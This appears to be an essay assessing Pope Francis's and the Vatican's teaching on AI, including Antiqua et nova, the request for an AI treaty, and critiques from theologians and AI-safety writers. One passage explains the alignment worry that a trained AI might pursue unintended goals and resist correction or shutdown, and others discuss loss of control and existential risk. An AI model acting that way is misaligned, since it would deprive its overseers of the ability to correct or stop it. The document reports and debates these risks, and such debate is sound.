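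Richards, however, wrongly blamed Francis for the prose. He mocked a long, bureaucratic passage about creating "a movement that will widen and involve other players", believing Paglia had read it out on the pope's behalf. The words were Paglia's own, and the Rome Call's *Speeches* page prints a version of them under his name. The mistake is understandable, because the organisers' press release introduces the pope's speech and then quotes Paglia.

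The address that Francis had prepared does not contain the passage, and it is more Catholic and less comfortable for the industry. In it, he named the principles of Catholic social teaching that he wanted to bring into technology, including solidarity and subsidiarity (the idea that decisions should be made at the lowest level able to make them). Smith and Kelly attended the conference, where Paglia read out the pope's complaint that "a select few know everything about us while we know nothing about them".

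### The request for binding law

Francis later went beyond voluntary promises, asking for a binding treaty and telling the G7 leaders that politics must act. The Wall Street Journal report found that the Vatican's and the technology companies' views only partly overlapped, and that some of the chief executives who visited him wanted to avoid the treaty. Disconnect, a newsletter very critical of the industry, expressed surprise in 2025 at how closely the Vatican's texts matched the arguments of AI's critics. It cited the warnings in *Antiqua et nova* about employers using AI to deskill workers and keep them under automated surveillance.

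If Francis had been serving the industry, he would hardly have asked for a treaty that parts of it opposed. But this defends him better than it defends the Rome Call. He praised the pledge in the same G7 address, and its organisers did not require signatories to support a treaty. Companies were still signing the voluntary text after his death. Salesforce joined in October 2025, more than five years after Paglia had called the pledge a first step. Renzo Pegoraro, the Academy's new president, said then that the task was "translating ethics into practice", according to the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025).

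Francis's request for a treaty was vague. He did not say which uses of AI it should prohibit, who would inspect companies or armies, or what would happen to a state that broke it. Leo XIV has since asked for a shared international framework in similarly general terms. *Soft Law in International AI Governance*, a paper from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, says that recent calls for international rules on AI "seldom include any specifics".

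The missing details matter because a binding treaty can still require little. Britain and others signed the first binding treaty on AI and human rights in September 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* explains that the treaty exempts activities that protect a state's national security interests and sets out no particular sanctions for governments that fail to comply. A government could cite the treaty as an answer to Francis's request, although the exemption could cover much of the military use that worried him.

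In Francis's defence, a new year message can't be expected to have the detail of a treaty, and the experts didn't know how to enforce one either. Benanti, who sat on a UN advisory body on AI, told Heuer that enforceability was "the real problem", because there is no global police force, and that he and his colleagues had "no solution". But Francis could have named a few forbidden uses without solving enforcement, as he did for weapons at the G7. He could have started with asylum decisions, which he had already said nobody should leave to an algorithm.

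## Whether he understood AI and its gravest risks

Francis would have needed a view of what AI is and might become to say which uses of it a treaty should forbid. The fullest such view he approved is in the Holy See's note *Antiqua et nova*. Two Vatican departments wrote it, but according to Catholic World Report's *AI, the Technocratic Paradigm, and Integral Human Fulfillment*, it "unmistakably presents" his concerns about the misuse of technology. On the main point, the departments could quote his own warning that the word "intelligence" can mislead when applied to AI.

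### Human and artificial intelligence

The departments thought that people were using the word "intelligence" for two different things. In AI research, they wrote, a system counts as intelligent if it gives the right sort of response, however it arrives at it. Their example was the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. In people, they argued, intelligence belongs to the whole person and is more than the ability to complete tasks.

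The departments took part of this from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who distinguished reasoning step by step from grasping a truth directly. They held that human intelligence includes both. It also depends on having a body, so an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset can teach a person something that no device working only with data could learn. People learn with and from one another. They also want to know why things are as they are, and the departments believed that this desire for truth ultimately leads to God. AI calculates from data, including records of human experience, and imitates some of the results of thought. The departments concluded that it is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

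They had a moral reason for insisting on this. If people treat human and machine intelligence as nearly the same, they may start to value one another by the work they can do, and an unconscious patient would then count for less than a healthy adult. This argument does not depend on AI being weak, and it becomes more pressing as AI improves.

The departments wrote that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, a claim that later systems might disprove. They also denied that AI can think at all, which no test could disprove because they had already rejected performance as the measure of thought.

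*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, describes the technology well in places. It says correctly that it is hard to trace how a deep neural network reaches a result, and that chatbots' falsehoods are hard to eliminate because the systems are built to imitate human work. But it describes current AI mainly as "narrow" systems with limited functions, such as translating languages, classifying images or answering questions, although a single commercial chatbot could already do all three when the note was published.

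### Those who valued the distinction

Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre on religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, considered the note's distinction between human and artificial intelligence one of its central contributions. In the Catholic magazine Commonweal, he traced the note's concerns to 1953, when Pius XII criticised a "technological spirit" that recognises only what people can calculate. Later popes, he wrote, had been slow to think about computers. Banchoff valued the note as an answer to people who assume that the brain's physical operations fully explain the mind. He called this assumption an article of faith, like the belief that a computer might become conscious if it ran fast enough. He conceded that the gap between human and artificial intelligence might close if machines ever reproduced consciousness and free will.

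Banchoff also thought the departments had cast convincing doubt on human-level AGI, but their argument does not support that conclusion. At most, they had shown that a machine able to do everything people do would still not be a person. AGI is usually defined by what a machine can do, so it would not need to be a person.

Banchoff's own reservation was that the departments had not fully dealt with AI's growing ability to pass for an intelligent, caring person, especially once companies put it into lifelike robots and give it access to people's messages and habits. The departments had written that AI can simulate empathy but never replicate it. Banchoff replied that this seemed true for now but might not remain so. He wanted governments to regulate the psychological effects of such systems, particularly on the young. His worry holds even if the departments are right about empathy, because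 a lonely user can become attached to a convincing imitation.

Alexander Filipović, a professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna, also admired the note's account of human beings, which he found modern and sensitive. But Filipović (2025) doubted that people can be separated so neatly from their technologies. He argued that people have always used tools to find out what is true, and that their relationships with machines change how they see themselves and the world. He did not consider this objection fatal, since the departments were not hostile to technology.

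Filipović's political criticism was more damaging. He found no discussion in the note of how to make AI a public good or of global regulation. The departments did ask for regulation in general terms, but did not repeat Francis's request for a binding AI treaty.

The distinction still has Catholic admirers. The National Catholic Register's *Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After ‘Antiqua et Nova’* (2026) praised the note's "timely insights" into AI's benefits and moral dangers.

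### Delio's objection

Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, thought the distinction was the problem. In *Too little, too late* (2025), an essay for the National Catholic Reporter, she argued that the Vatican lacks a model joining science and religion with which to assess technology properly. In her view, the church still imagines God as complete and self-sufficient, and creation as something to protect from technology. She prefers a theology in which God becomes real through evolution and technology is part of that process. She cited the biologist Lynn Margulis, who regarded the shells of clams and snails as a kind of technology.

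Delio therefore rejected the description of AI as a tool, which she found in both Francis and Leo XIV. In her view, "the AI train departed decades ago, and the church was not on board." Drawing on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who believed that evolution moves towards greater consciousness, she suggested that people and AI might collaborate in the next stage of evolution. She warned that rigidly dividing human from artificial intelligence risks "categorical fundamentalism", the assumption that our present categories cover every possible kind of mind.

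Delio's warning about categories is good, because the departments had defined thinking in a way that no machine could satisfy. But she made the church sound more defensive than it was. The departments had called technological progress part of God's plan for creation. In *Laudate Deum*, his 2023 text on climate change, Francis had even quoted Donna Haraway, one of the theorists of human-machine hybrids on whom Delio relied.

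Delio's alternative also gives little help with practical choices. If technology is simply the way evolution continues, it is hard to say why anyone should refuse a particular machine, such as an autonomous weapon. She agreed that AI needs ethical frameworks but did not show how her theology would supply them.

Delio objected to the church's metaphysics more than to Francis. An essay from the Center for Christogenesis, which she founded, similarly described the note's concerns as good but said they missed the point because they rested on a medieval idea of the person. In June 2026 she criticised Leo's encyclical on much the same grounds in *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*.

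### What the texts contain on AGI and catastrophe

Delio wanted the church to be less wary of AI. People who fear an AI catastrophe were glad the church was wary, but doubted it was worried about the right things.

An early example comes from LessWrong, an online forum where many of them write. Two days after the Vatican released the Peace message, *Pope Francis shares thoughts on responsible AI development* (corruptedCatapillar, 2023) linked to it and drew four short comments. One reader, who did not regard the Vatican as a moral guide, was surprised to be so pleased with the message and found little to disagree with, but wondered whether it was "too vague to have a high impact". A Catholic reader replied that the vagueness was just "Vatican-speak". This reader's more serious complaint was that there was still no understanding of how powerful new AI models would be. The reader said that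 Catholics generally doubted AGI was possible, for philosophical and theological reasons, and would care more about AI ethics than about alignment, but expected them to be "natural allies" of any movement to pause or slow AI.

These were passing remarks by two people and are not reliable evidence of what safety researchers in general thought. Researchers seem to have published few detailed judgments of Francis. Max Tegmark, commenting on the G7 address, took it as support for keeping future AI under human control.

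The Catholic reader's complaint is only partly true of *Antiqua et nova*, which appeared thirteen months later. The departments defined AGI as "a single system capable of operating across all cognitive domains". They noted that some people expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, while others fear it could "eclipse the human person". They called these possibilities hypothetical but did not rule them out. When they returned to AGI near the end of the note, their concern was that people might look to AI for meaning and make an idol of it.

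*Antiqua et Nova* discusses "existential risk" separately, in its section on war. It says that it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. Some AI researchers, it reports, therefore see a threat to the survival of entire regions "or even of humanity itself", a danger that "demands serious attention". The next paragraph, however, calls such risks theoretical and says that "the more immediate and pressing concern" is misuse by people with malicious intentions.

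Loss of control comes up much earlier, in a passage about responsibility. The departments wrote that as AI models become better at learning independently, the ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish". They asked how to ensure that AI works for people's good "and not against them", but did not answer and turned to the duties of those who make and use it.

The existential danger that the departments named therefore came from weapons, and they ranked misuse as more urgent. They recognised that people might lose control of AI, but they never said that this could lead to human extinction, which is the main worry of many alignment researchers.

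### Tools, thinking and danger

People who think of AI as a tool tend to blame any disaster on whoever was using it, because a tool has no aims of its own. The departments reasoned this way about misuse, calling AI an extension of human power, "like any tool", and pointing to the atrocities in human history as a warning. Better morals and clear legal responsibility are sensible remedies if bad intentions are the main danger, but they are much less useful against harm that nobody intended.

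People can also lose control of a tool, as the operators of the Chernobyl reactor did, so this view leaves room for accidents. But alignment researchers worry that an AI system, unlike a reactor, could pursue goals of its own. Developers train a system by rewarding certain results, and it may learn to pursue something other than what they wanted. If it were capable enough, it might also resist correction, since it could not reach its goal once people had switched it off. The departments assumed that this problem would not arise. In the paragraph where they raised the loss of control, they wrote that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". Francis had made the same assumption at the G7, when he described machines as choosing between ways to reach a goal that people had set.

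Denying that machines really think also does not address the risks they pose. A chess program has no body, friends or love of truth, yet it beats every grandmaster. The departments came close to admitting this in a footnote, writing that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". But an AI system would need only functional intelligence to design a pathogen or break into a power grid. The Vatican could therefore accept everything that safety researchers say about AI's capabilities without changing its teaching on the soul.

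Two people who follow the Vatican's work on AI made a similar point about Leo's encyclical in ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude*, a 2026 commentary and podcast. John-Clark Levin, a researcher at Kurzweil Technologies, thought Leo was right, in a narrow theological sense, that today's AI does not understand what it produces, but feared that ordinary readers would conclude that it "can't do dangerous things that in humans require deep understanding". Tim Hwang, of the Institute for Christian Machine Intelligence, suggested that Aquinas's philosophy offers a way to separate what a system can do from whether it has a soul. *Antiqua et nova* could be misread in the same way, because its main text denies that AI can think, while its concession about AGI is in a footnote.

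### The same gap under Leo XIV

Safety researchers and writers had much more to say in May 2026, when Leo published *Magnifica humanitas*. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, welcomed much of it, but in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI* he called it "bizarre" that such a wide-ranging document did not discuss the risk to humanity from a misaligned superintelligence. He blamed "intelligence denial", the belief that AI can only imitate intelligence, which he thought easily led people to assume that AI could never seriously challenge human beings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTMH*, a long commentary in his AI newsletter, similarly argued that Leo had denied that AI could be a mind and was therefore left with "relatively mundane" dangers.

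Neither man was judging Francis, and their complaint fits him less well. Levin, in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, pointed out that *Antiqua et nova* had mentioned both AGI and catastrophic risk, while Leo's encyclical mentioned neither explicitly. This also weakens Häggström's explanation, because the departments under Francis had denied just as firmly that AI could think and still wrote about existential risk. The doctrine may make it easier to leave the subject out, but something else must have influenced Leo's decision.

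Leo's encyclical explains AI development better than *Antiqua et nova* does. Leo wrote that developers do not design every detail of an AI system but create a framework within which its intelligence "grows", and that even they have a limited understanding of how it works. Häggström praised this passage. It comes closer to the alignment problem than the statement in *Antiqua et nova* that AI pursues the goals people assign to it.

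The few sentences in *Antiqua et nova* did not satisfy people who wanted the Vatican to study the subject. Hart's December 2025 report for The Verge, *The race to AGI-pill the pope*, says Levin had assembled about three dozen academics, researchers and priests to persuade the Vatican to take AGI seriously. He wanted a formal scientific consultation on AGI, probably under one of the pontifical academies. Francis had held a similar consultation on climate change, but Levin's request suggests that Francis had not begun one on AGI. In November 2025 Levin went to an audience with Leo, but could only hand a letter to one of the pope's secretaries.

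Levin told Hart that nobody he had discussed AGI with at the Vatican had dismissed it as impossible. This is some evidence against the LessWrong reader's belief that Catholic philosophy makes it hard to take AGI seriously, though people who agree to meet a campaigner are likely to be more open-minded than their colleagues.

Wiaterek wrote in *Vatican Request for Information on the State of AI* that many people in AI safety were impatient for an official Vatican document on the most advanced AI, almost a year after Francis had approved *Antiqua et nova*. They had an essay on superintelligence by his former adviser Paolo Benanti, but it was not an official statement of the Holy See. Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster* reported that Benanti has since made clear that he thinks nobody should build superintelligence. Francis did not say this in any of his main texts on AI, and an adviser's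 later opinion is poor evidence of what Francis believed. Compact also suggested that the Vatican holds back because superintelligence is a disputed idea and the church does not want later developments to contradict what it says.

### The case for putting present harms first

Some commentators thought Francis had his priorities right. The newsletter Disconnect praised his message for the 2024 World Day of Social Communications because it "remained grounded in tangible realities" of how people were using AI, and judged that well-informed advisers had prepared the text. On this view, a pope does more good by speaking about asylum seekers whom an algorithm rejects than about machines that nobody has built yet, because the victims already exist and governments know roughly how to help them.

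People have since defended Leo in the same way. In her Verge report *The Pope isn’t AGI-pilled*, Field thought there were good reasons to leave superintelligence out of the encyclical. ChinaTalk's Catholic analyst gave one reason, that a society that fails to deal with AI's current problems will be badly placed to deal with future ones. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher known for his scepticism about the industry's claims, had no complaint either, and after meeting Leo he called him "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders" in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026).

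This is a good argument for spending more time on present harms, but a weak one for ignoring catastrophic risk. Governments can compensate someone an algorithm has treated unfairly and then correct the algorithm. They could not correct a mistake that killed everyone, so they would have to act before they were certain of the danger. Levin told Hart that anyone who waited for perfect certainty would be too late. The objection mostly does not apply to *Antiqua et nova*, which puts misuse first but still asks for serious attention to existential risk, though it does not say what anyone should do about that risk.

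The Catholic reader on LessWrong foresaw that people who disagree about which danger is worse can still want the same policy, and under Leo this has partly come true. Leo asked for political involvement "capable of slowing things down". In *Let’s disarm AI, says Pope Leo*, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, took up his call to "disarm" the technology. Francis had given such campaigners less to cite, because he did not ask companies in any of his main texts on AI to stop or slow their development of more powerful systems.
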